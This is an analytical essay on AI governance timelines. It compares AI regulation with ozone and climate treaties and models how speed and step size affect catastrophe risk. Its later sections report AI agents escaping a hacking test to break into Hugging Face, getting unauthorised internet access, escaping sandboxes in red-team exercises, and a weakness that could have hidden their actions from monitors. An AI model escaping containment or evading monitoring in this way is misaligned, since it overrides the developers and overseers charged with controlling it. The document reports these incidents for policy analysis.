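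## Is there time to respond, and who would have to act?

A year's delay is worth having only if somebody can impose it. Governments took more than a decade to limit the pollutants that people most often compare with AI, and they may have less time to limit AI. But far fewer people would have to agree to limits on AI, and some of them say they want limits.

### From first warning to binding rule

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would destroy ozone. In 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to little beyond research. They signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and took longer to act on other pollutants.

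| Hazard | Scientific warning | Binding rule | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | Molina and Rowland, 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 |
| Climate change | Charney's committee, 1979 | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 18 |
| Climate change | Charney's committee, 1979 | Paris Agreement, 2015 | 36 |
| Leaded petrol | American doctors, 1925 | First US limits, 1973 | 48 |

These intervals depend on which warning and which rule one counts. In 1896, a century before Kyoto, the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated how much warming carbon dioxide would cause. Kyoto set targets only for industrialised countries and took effect in 2005, and the United States never ratified it. The Paris Agreement obliges countries to submit plans but not to meet their targets. The United States has left it twice, most recently on 27 January 2026, according to Zaelke's *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the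 World Twice*.

By this measure, AI policy has not been especially slow. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, and the European Union's rules for developers of general-purpose AI began to apply 11 years later. But those rules mostly concern testing and reporting, whereas the Montreal Protocol required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs.

Formal talks on the ozone protocol began in December 1986 and took only nine months of the 13 years before the agreement. Disputes about the science and waiting for manufacturers to stop objecting took up most of the rest, so an industry that admits the danger early could save a lot of time.

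### Six doublings in two years

METR's estimates of how fast AI time horizons double have ranged from about seven months, for 2019 to 2025, to about three months for models since 2024. Several later estimates are close to four. If the horizon doubles every d months, then over T months it grows by a factor of

2^(T/d)

Here is what that means for a two-year negotiation:

| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Growth in time horizon |
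|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.4 | 11 times |
| 4 months | 6 | 64 times |
| 3 months | 8 | 256 times |

Suppose diplomats start negotiating a treaty when the best AI system can complete 16-hour tasks half the time. If that task length doubles every four months, then by the time they sign the treaty two years later, the best system could complete 1,024-hour tasks half the time. That is about six months of full-time work. Any limit designed for the first system would be badly out of date.

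The trend may not hold, though. If it continued for the 13 years that the ozone response took, the time horizon would grow from 16 hours to 4.4 billion years of full-time work. Growth has to slow long before then, most likely because of a shortage of chips, electricity or money, but nobody knows whether that will happen in two years or ten. METR also has trouble measuring horizons much beyond a day, as its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. A system that can do tasks 64 times as long is not necessarily 64 times as useful or as dangerous.

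New technology usually takes time to have effects outside the laboratory. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in 1882, but American factories took about four decades to get half their mechanical power from electric motors, partly because owners had to redesign their buildings. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), a paper from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, cites an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by only about 0.5% over ten years. He made the estimate in 2024, before AI agents were very useful, but the gap between AI's test scores and its results in offices suggests that he was right to expect slow gains.

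Slow adoption gives governments more time to deal with job loss, but it helps much less with harm that starts inside an AI company, because the agents that hacked Hugging Face didn't need any customers. AI companies also quickly use their own models to build the next ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's computing power within 6 to 12 months. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as giving about a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year on the present course. Both figures are personal judgements that don't follow from time horizons alone.

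Josephine Schwab, who has worked on both climate and AI governance, argues in *What AI governance can learn from climate* that people working on AI are ignoring the lessons of climate policy and have "a narrower window to act". *Governing the unprecedented*, also by Schwab, estimates that window at decades for climate and perhaps a few years for AI. She seems right about harms that need only a capable system, but for harms that depend on widespread use, the window may be closer to climate's than she suggests.

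### A short supply chain

AI has few leading developers, and even fewer companies supply them. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train large models. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced chips and depends on machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells. A handful of governments could therefore restrict the largest training runs without monitoring every programmer.

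Fossil fuels also look concentrated if one counts producers instead of drivers. In a 2017 report, the Carbon Majors project traced 71% of industrial greenhouse gas emissions since 1988 to 100 producers. These producers were still hard to control, because governments owned many of them and billions of people depended on what they sold. An agreement is easier to negotiate and inspect when few companies are involved, but the parties still have to want it.

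Rich companies can also outspend the officials who supervise them. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than a major laboratory spends in a week. Technology companies spent $175 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, over 50% more than four years earlier. Without their own computers and specialists, regulators have to rely largely on what developers choose to tell them.

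Controls on hardware work slowly too. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep* quotes Praveen Agrawal, an executive at the bank OakNorth, who expects the data centres already under construction to keep AI progress on track through 2028 even if Congress restricts new ones. A limit on how companies use existing chips could take effect much sooner, but inspectors would need access to the data centres.

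### How long the followers take to catch up

A limit on the leading companies provides only as much time to respond as other developers need to catch up, and many of those developers publish their models' weights. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025 it put the average gap at about three months. Epoch AI used different methods for the two estimates, so the gap may not have shrunk that much.

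At a rate of one doubling every four months, a one-year lag means an eightfold difference in time horizon, and a three-month lag means a difference of about 1.7 times. Benchmarks may understate the gap if followers train their models to do well on them. But even a weaker open model can be capable enough to worry about. Anthropic said that Kimi K2.7 could find the software flaws that led the US government to restrict Fable 5.

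The followers' lag would probably shrink if only the leaders slowed down. But followers might not keep advancing at their old pace, because they learn from the leaders' papers and train on answers from the leaders' models, and a slowdown would leave them less to copy. They also need chips, so hardware controls could slow them too.

Even a short lag before open models catch up is useful. If a developer gives banks and hospitals early access to a model that finds security flaws, they can repair their software before criminals get an equally capable open model. Three months may be enough time for those repairs, though it is far too short to negotiate a treaty.

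### Rival governments

Wilkinson and colleagues regard competition between the United States and China as the main obstacle to a global agreement. In their view, the US has no incentive to restrict its AI companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and China can't let outside inspectors examine its model weights and training methods. Neither country could easily check whether the other was cheating.

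Rivalry doesn't always prevent agreement. The Soviet Union signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and that December it agreed with the United States to destroy a class of nuclear missiles and allow inspections on its territory. But neither side gained a military advantage from CFCs, and the missile talks had taken six years, long enough for 18 doublings at the present rate.

In September 2026, after Chatham House published its paper, the US announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei (2026) praised in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline doesn't limit anything by itself, but the Vienna Convention didn't limit CFCs either, and it gave governments a place to negotiate the treaty that did.

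*Notes from the other existential risk* argues against dismissing China. Climate campaigners long saw the country as obstructive, especially after the 2009 Copenhagen summit, but it now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels. The essay also suggests that talk of an arms race suits American companies that would rather avoid strict rules. That is a reasonable suspicion, but China might think that slowing its AI research would mean giving up an advantage over the United States, which building solar panels did not require.

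Schwab wants any AI treaty to penalize countries that leave, as the Montreal Protocol did through trade restrictions and the Paris Agreement did not. She suggests conditions on market access, or rules that make outsiders liable for harm. Access to advanced chips would be an even stronger inducement for most countries. It would work less well on the US and China, the two that matter most, because the US controls much of the chip technology and already restricts China's access to chips.

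### Leaders who say their product is dangerous

Oil companies understood the danger of their product and spent years casting doubt on it. In 2023 Geoffrey Supran and colleagues showed that Exxon's own scientists had predicted global warming accurately from the late 1970s, while the company's public statements stressed uncertainty. AI executives, by contrast, often warn publicly about the dangers of theirs. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Amodei gave a 1 in 4 chance that things would go "really, really badly", and Musk warned of "civilization destruction".

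Many people doubt the companies' motives. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late*, a column first published in the Financial Times, suggests that the companies may want to rest from an expensive race, form a comfortable cartel with tame regulators, or head off outside regulation. Hashim and colleagues report that signatories of the "MisAnthropic Statement", who include the psychologist Steven Pinker, accuse Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation".

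The details of Amodei's proposals only partly support the charge. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that his law would apply only to the most advanced developers and spare smaller companies. It would also let states set stricter rules and wouldn't protect developers from lawsuits. A company trying to shut out small competitors would probably ask for the reverse. But NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* reports that he wants limited exemptions from antitrust law so that AI companies can coordinate on safety. He also supports controls on chip exports to China, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals.

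A rule can be good for the public even if a company supports it for selfish reasons, as DuPont's support for the ozone treaty showed. The Irish Times column similarly points out that banks, drug makers and nuclear plants are rightly regulated. The greater worry is that admitting a danger doesn't remove the incentive to create it. Resources observes that without federal rules, no AI company has a reason to slow down, even if it is clearly concerned.

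### What the admissions have led to

The phrase "pacing the frontier" comes from a July 2026 open letter, which Amodei linked to in his September essay. He thought the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. By 2026 he believed that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic committed to only one of his proposals, which was to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

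Later that month Amodei, Altman, Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a White House accord with President Trump. AP describes it as voluntary and focused on measures such as internal and external safety audits. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

On 30 November Amodei went further and asked Congress for a binding law. The law would require developers to assess risks before training a new model or using it internally, and let regulators block training or release. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days, a "speed limit", before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass humans.

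Anthropic's waiting period is 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei argues that even a short wait stops a new model from going straight to work on the next one, and he may lengthen the wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the offer hopelessly small. He assumes that reaching a critical level would take six more generations of models, so the waits would total only 12 weeks. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects to the wider strategy, arguing that a company that races to the front to set a good example also encourages its rivals to race.

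Very little of this is compulsory.

| Measure | Date | Can anyone enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties on general-purpose AI | From August 2025 | Yes, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California's SB 53 | From January 2026 | Yes, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | July 2026 | No |
| White House accord | September 2026 | No |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | November 2026 | No, the company calls it an experiment |

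SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Its maximum fine is about equal to 16 minutes of Anthropic's average revenue in the first half of 2026. Neither SB 53 nor the European law limits how capable a model may be or how fast a company may improve it.

Stronger laws are possible in 2027. Democrats will take control of Congress in January, but Trump can veto their bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Hashim and colleagues describe a revised FRONTIER Act, which would set minimum national standards and treat AI that improves itself as a catastrophic risk. They think the states offer the best chance of fast action. A report commissioned by California's governor recommends giving the state power to cap self-improvement and to order emergency shutdowns, and his successor has promised to start work on it in January.

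California has shown that it can legislate quickly. SB 53 took effect about a year after it was introduced, enough time for three doublings, compared with six during a two-year negotiation. However, SB 53 was a mild law, passed after the governor vetoed a stricter one in 2024, so the recommended powers may well take longer.

### Would a crisis speed things up?

Wilkinson and colleagues think binding global rules may become possible only after an AI disaster. They cite the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to stricter rules on how much capital banks must hold. The crisis hit all major economies at once, and central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and powers to respond. By contrast, the WannaCry attack of 2017, which infected over 200,000 computers and disrupted British hospitals, led to reforms in Britain but very little international regulation, because no international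 body had the job of responding. They therefore recommend drafting treaties and setting up emergency shutdown procedures in advance.

The history of drug safety suggests that governments can respond to a disaster faster when a bill is already prepared. In late 1961 the makers of thalidomide, a sedative, withdrew it after it had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. The US Congress passed a much stricter drug law within a year, even though the drug had never gone on sale there. Britain, where the drug had been sold, didn't pass its Medicines Act until 1968. One reason for the difference is that US Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959 and had a bill ready.

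A quick response to a disaster can be narrow. Governments adopted two nuclear treaties five months after the Chernobyl disaster, but these covered only warning other countries about accidents and providing help afterwards. Governments did not adopt a treaty on operating reactors safely until 1994. Waiting for a crisis before acting is also a poor plan if the first serious one might be too large to recover from.

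*Notes from the other existential risk* suggests that a crisis alone is unlikely to achieve much. Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 didn't change climate policy in proportion to the problem. The essay uses the writer Roman Krznaric's theory that rapid change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement and ready-made ideas at the same time. It argues that AI policy has plenty of ideas but no broad movement, and that the shock of the Hugging Face hack was already fading. The White House accord and the bills came after the essay, so the hack may have had more effect than the essay suggested, though most of these measures are still voluntary or unfinished.

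The essay also criticizes climate campaigners for treating 1.5°C of warming as a cliff edge, because they then had to explain in 2024, the first year above it, why all was not lost. Schwab, however, wants to make specific capability thresholds legally binding before a model can be released. The two views can be reconciled if lawmakers present a threshold as a reason for more safeguards and don't claim to know where disaster begins.

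Campaigners also relied too much on facts and fear. In an Anthropic survey that the essay cites, 64% of people worried about losing jobs and only 27% about AI escaping human control. Talking about jobs and children would probably bring in more supporters. But those supporters might be satisfied with laws on jobs and children, which would do little to stop a dangerous training run.

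## Does advancing in small steps lower the total risk?

Even if laws come too slowly, gradual progress might give people some protection. Developers who improve AI a little at a time can notice a fault while it is minor and fix it before they build the next system. The forum essay on takeoff speeds concludes that a slow takeoff is probably safer than a fast one, though not clearly so, because the small steps that let engineers catch problems also encourage everyone to stop checking.

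The case for small steps is mostly common sense. The less a new system differs from one that engineers know to be safe, the less likely it is to be suddenly catastrophic, and the easier it is to work out what went wrong. Small steps also let outsiders see which projects are approaching something dangerous, so governments have time to step in. In a fast takeoff, the outcome might depend on the competence of one small team.

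Even a small change can cause a disaster, and lessons from weak systems may not apply to strong ones. A slow takeoff probably also produces many advanced systems instead of one. Each new project, and each attempt to modify a working system, is another chance to get something wrong. People also grow less careful as machines improve. Hardly anyone checks a calculator's sums by hand, so most people would never notice if one occasionally gave a slightly wrong answer.

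The essay adds that people examine a danger more carefully when they can see the moment it begins. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Before CERN, the European physics laboratory, switched on its largest collider in 2008, physicists reviewed whether it could create anything dangerous to the Earth. Gradual AI progress has fewer such moments, and each step can seem too minor for a full review. However, the 1945 and 2008 reviews were both reassuring, so nobody knows whether a worrying answer would have stopped either project. Some steps in AI progress do get examined, since AI companies test models before release, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after such tests.

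### Twenty steps at one per cent

Suppose developers take 20 steps towards very capable AI, and each has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If p is the risk per step and n is the number of steps, the total risk is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

If each of 20 steps has a 99% chance of success, independent of the others, the total risk of failure is about 18%. Anyone who judged the steps one at a time would see only a 1% risk. A single leap over the same distance would be safer if its risk were below 18%.

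Smaller steps therefore lower the total risk only if the risk per step falls fast enough to make up for the larger number of steps. The table below starts from 20 steps with a 1% risk each and shows the total risk if developers make the same progress in fewer or more steps.

| Number of steps | If each step carries 1%, whatever its size | If risk is proportional to step size | If risk is proportional to step size squared |
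|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 34% |
| 20 | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 40 | 33% | 18% | 10% |

If the risk of a step grows with the square of its size, a step half as large is a quarter as dangerous. Two such steps then carry about half the risk of one full step, which fits the hope expressed in the essay. This is plausible if disasters mostly come from changes too large for engineers to understand. A fixed 1% risk per step is more plausible for dangers that come with every new model, such as the chance that somebody steals its weights.

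Checking between steps also changes the total risk. If engineers catch nine in ten dangerous steps in time, the risk per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the total over 20 steps falls to 2%. But if they become complacent and the share they catch falls steadily from nine in ten at the first step to none at the last, the total is about 10%.

The 18% figure is correct only if the steps are independent, which they may not be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a whole line of research is dangerous, in which case every step carries a 10% risk, and a 90% chance that it is harmless. The first step still carries a 1% risk, but the total over 20 steps is only 9%. If all 20 are safe, the chance that the research is dangerous falls from 10% to about 1.3%. Relaxing after a series of safe steps would then be reasonable, and even according to the essay, such complacency isn't entirely foolish. But if the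 danger begins only at some threshold, 20 safe steps below it are weak evidence that the next one will be safe.

NASA became too relaxed about damage to the space shuttle. From 1981, hot gas damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on several flights. Each shuttle returned safely, so managers gradually accepted these warning signs, a pattern the sociologist Diane Vaughan later called "the normalization of deviance". In January 1986, on the 25th mission, a seal failed and all seven astronauts aboard *Challenger* died. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. At 1 in 100, the chance of losing at least one shuttle in 25 flights is 22%.

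### Small steps and slow steps

A company can take small steps quickly, so the number of steps doesn't determine how speed affects risk. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk that respond differently to speed. State risk builds up for as long as one stays in a dangerous condition. For example, every year that countries keep nuclear weapons ready to launch brings another chance of nuclear war. Transition risk comes from moving from one level of technology to the next. Bostrom compared it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger.

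Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, turned this distinction into an economic model. The chance that civilisation survives is

S = e^(−X)

where X is the cumulative risk, meaning the hazard rate (roughly, the chance of catastrophe per year) added up over time. If X is 0.1, the chance of survival is about 90%.

In a simplified version of the model, the hazard rate is c·vᶻ. Here v is the speed of technological progress, c is a constant, and z describes how sharply the hazard responds to speed. Crossing a range of technology of length L takes L/v years, so

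X = c·vᶻ × L/v = c·L·v^(z−1)

Halving the speed doubles X if z is 0, leaves it unchanged if z is 1, and halves it if z is 2. With c at 1% a year, L at 10 and an initial speed of 1, the chances of catastrophe are as follows:

| z | The hazard rate depends on | Chance of catastrophe at full speed | At half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The level of technology, not the speed | 10% | 18% |
| 1 | Speed | 10% | 10% |
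| 2 | Speed squared | 10% | 5% |

When z is 0, slow progress prolongs the danger. When z is 1, each discovery carries the same risk whether it comes early or late, as in the minefield. When z is 2, haste itself adds danger, perhaps because testers can't keep up.

Pollution damage may resemble the case where z is 0, and a dangerous AI transition may resemble the case where z is 2, though this is an interpretation rather than a result of the model. The harm from coal smoke depends on how many years people breathe it, so a country that gets through its smoky stage in 30 years instead of 60 suffers roughly half as much. An AI developer that moves through a dangerous stage twice as fast has half as long to study each system, so the risk per month could more than double. On this interpretation, moving faster lowers the total harm from pollution but raises the total risk from a dangerous change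 in AI capability.

Speed matters for climate change too, because forests and corals cope better with slow warming. AI also creates state risk, which grows the longer a dangerous situation lasts, since criminals can misuse a model for as long as they have access to it. A slower schedule could therefore reduce the danger of building the next system while prolonging the danger from the current ones.

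### The economic case for going faster

Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that if the hazard depends only on the level of technology, faster progress never raises the total risk. Either technology will eventually make the world safe, in which case faster progress brings safety sooner, or it never will, in which case a catastrophe is inevitable at any speed. Stopping progress permanently is the worst choice in this version of the model, because even a hazard of 0.1% a year adds up to a 63% chance of catastrophe over a thousand years.

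They also give a reason to expect technology to become safer. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they give up more consumption for safety. The hazard can therefore rise and then fall (a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve), as air pollution has in many rich countries. In one simulation where the economy could grow by 2% a year and the hazard starts at 0.1% a year, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of long-term survival by only about 0.7 percentage points, from roughly 65%.

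Speed can also be harmful in their framework. In one example, safety measures improve with time regardless of how fast technology advances, and speeding up the technology cuts the chance of survival to zero. AI safety may partly work like this. If researchers need a certain number of years to learn how to detect a deceptive model, faster progress would bring more capable models before anyone could check them.

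For transition risk, the dividing line is at z = 1 if governments do not respond, with slower progress safer above it. It moves if governments respond as well as possible and already give up some consumption for safety. Faster progress then lowers risk, at least for a brief acceleration, whenever

z < 1 + β/(γ − 1)

where β is how sharply the hazard falls as people give up consumption, and γ (which must be greater than 1) is how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If both are 2, the dividing line is at 3, so going faster would reduce risk even when z is 2. This happens partly because a more dangerous period prompts stricter precautions. Some precautions also cover several dangers at once. A city that tests its sewage for new viruses, for example, gets protection against every laboratory nearby for the same price.

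In slides for the same paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say that to favour faster AI on these grounds, someone would have to believe that AI will speed up technology in general, that the hazard will not rise much more than in proportion to speed, and that policymakers will balance consumption and safety well. The last condition looks doubtful, since most limits on AI are still voluntary. They also say that the result has no bearing on how strictly to regulate the use of AI, or on whether to slow particular kinds of AI development.

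A later version of the paper, from December 2025, concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk "is typically positive and may easily be high", as Trammell and Aschenbrenner put it in their abstract. A business newsletter, 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), takes this as an argument against slowing down, and claims that slower progress is safer only under "extremely narrow conditions". That is too strong, because the safest speed can be above zero and still below the present one. Suppose state risk adds a hazard of a per year and transition risk adds c·v². Then

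X = L × (a/v + c·v)

and the safest speed is √(a/c). With a at 0.25%, c at 1% and L at 10, the chance of catastrophe is 12% at the present speed of 1, 10% at half that speed, and 12% again at a quarter of it. Slowing down helps up to a point, and then the extra years in danger start to outweigh the benefit.

### What a delay has to achieve

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the same distinction to AI companies. It models the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost all mental work. Operating an AI model adds risk every month, while building a stronger one adds risk for each unit of capability gained, however long that takes. Slowing down therefore leaves the risk from new capability unchanged and adds months of risk from operating existing models. A delay lowers the total risk only if safety research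 reduces later risk by more than the waiting adds.

The main example uses judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in a permanent loss of human control. The median estimates in surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites are only 5% to 10%, and Gan also runs the model with lower figures. If the company first spends 12 months on safety research without advancing, X falls from 1.386 to 0.511, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 40%. The 12 months of waiting account for only 0.018 of the 0.511, because the company's models are not yet very dangerous.

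The 40% figure was another of the group's judgements rather than a finding, and Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match it. The match requires each month of research to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. Nobody has measured how much a month of research actually removes, and if safety research achieved almost nothing, the pause would slightly increase the total risk.

The timing of a pause matters a great deal in this example. Gan assumes that danger rises steeply with capability, so three-quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months. A company could go 15 months without a disaster and still have most of the danger ahead of it. By the end, running the newest model for one more month would carry a more than 40% risk of disaster even if development had stopped, so a pause that late would have to include switching the model off.

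### After the Hugging Face hack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Advocates of small steps hope people will learn from early, survivable failures like this one. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find until four days later that its agents were probably responsible.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety. The company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

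In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, some agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it found no easy way for them to do this without its monitors detecting them. It repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause.

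The exercise also benefited other people by uncovering a serious flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many websites use. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying fault in February without knowing that it was a security problem, but they didn't release a new version until OpenAI told them.

The US government's response was weaker. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the hack, and the White House accord that companies signed in September is voluntary. In June the government had moved much faster, ordering Anthropic to suspend foreign access to Fable 5 three days after its release.

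### Correction or habituation?

Some of this looks like correction. OpenAI and Anthropic gave up training time although no law required it, though public anger and the threat of regulation gave them good reasons to. OpenAI also reacted strongly to a lesser failure the second time. The hack of another company led to a partial pause, whereas in September OpenAI stopped both training and internal use of its most capable models over limited internet access. If people were simply getting used to such failures, we would expect them to react less each time. Stopping internal use also reduced the risk from running existing models, which a pause in training alone would not have done.

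There are also signs of habituation. The September failure came about three weeks after OpenAI had allowed its largest run to go ahead, so the August repairs were not enough. On 22 October, three weeks after training had resumed, METR and Redwood Research said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the repairs.

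OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, as part of a review that began after the July hack. The number may be that large because the company is searching thoroughly, because such incidents have become routine, or both. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the risk per step is going up or down without knowing how many agents ran and for how long.

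The two pauses lasted 25 days in total. Even if they had stopped all progress at OpenAI, the delay would have been only about a fifth of the four months that AI time horizons have recently taken to double. There is fairly good evidence that a visible failure leads to repairs, but much less that it delays the next step until outsiders have checked those repairs.

### Deciding in advance what a warning means

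Many researchers, like those at Chatham House, expect strict AI rules to come only after a harmful incident or a near miss. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, worries that institutions will not be able to learn from such incidents in time. AI companies' safety policies mostly cover how to prevent failures, and much less how companies and governments should respond together. For example, existing policies have no clear plan for a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself, so companies and governments would be discussing their response for the first time during the crisis.

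Gradual progress makes agreement harder if nobody knows where the danger begins. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to pool enough money to avoid a simulated climate disaster. When they did not know how much was enough, or how bad the disaster would be, cooperation collapsed, even among players who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. Each expected the others to contribute too little. AI companies that disagree about which capability is dangerous have a similar reason to doubt that their rivals will stop.

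As a remedy, Mengesha proposes a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their plans in advance. Each plan would state what event would trigger a response, what the organisation would do, and what resources it would commit. A company might also post a bond, which it would lose if the event occurred and it did nothing. Under this scheme, OpenAI could have specified before July how long it would stop after an escape and who would check the repairs before it restarted. That commitment would be harder to relax after a series of harmless incidents.

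Companies have reasons to resist making a public commitment, because it limits their freedom to bargain with regulators and respond to competitors. Badly chosen triggers could also do damage, since frequent false alarms would make people ignore the registry and triggers set too high would let harm build up.

A registry also needs an event to prompt a report, which accumulative harm may not provide. Li and colleagues note that when institutions repeatedly rely on similar AI recommendations, they may reinforce a bias across many cases. If loan officers at many banks did this, the same bias could affect thousands of applicants, and no single refusal would look like an incident.
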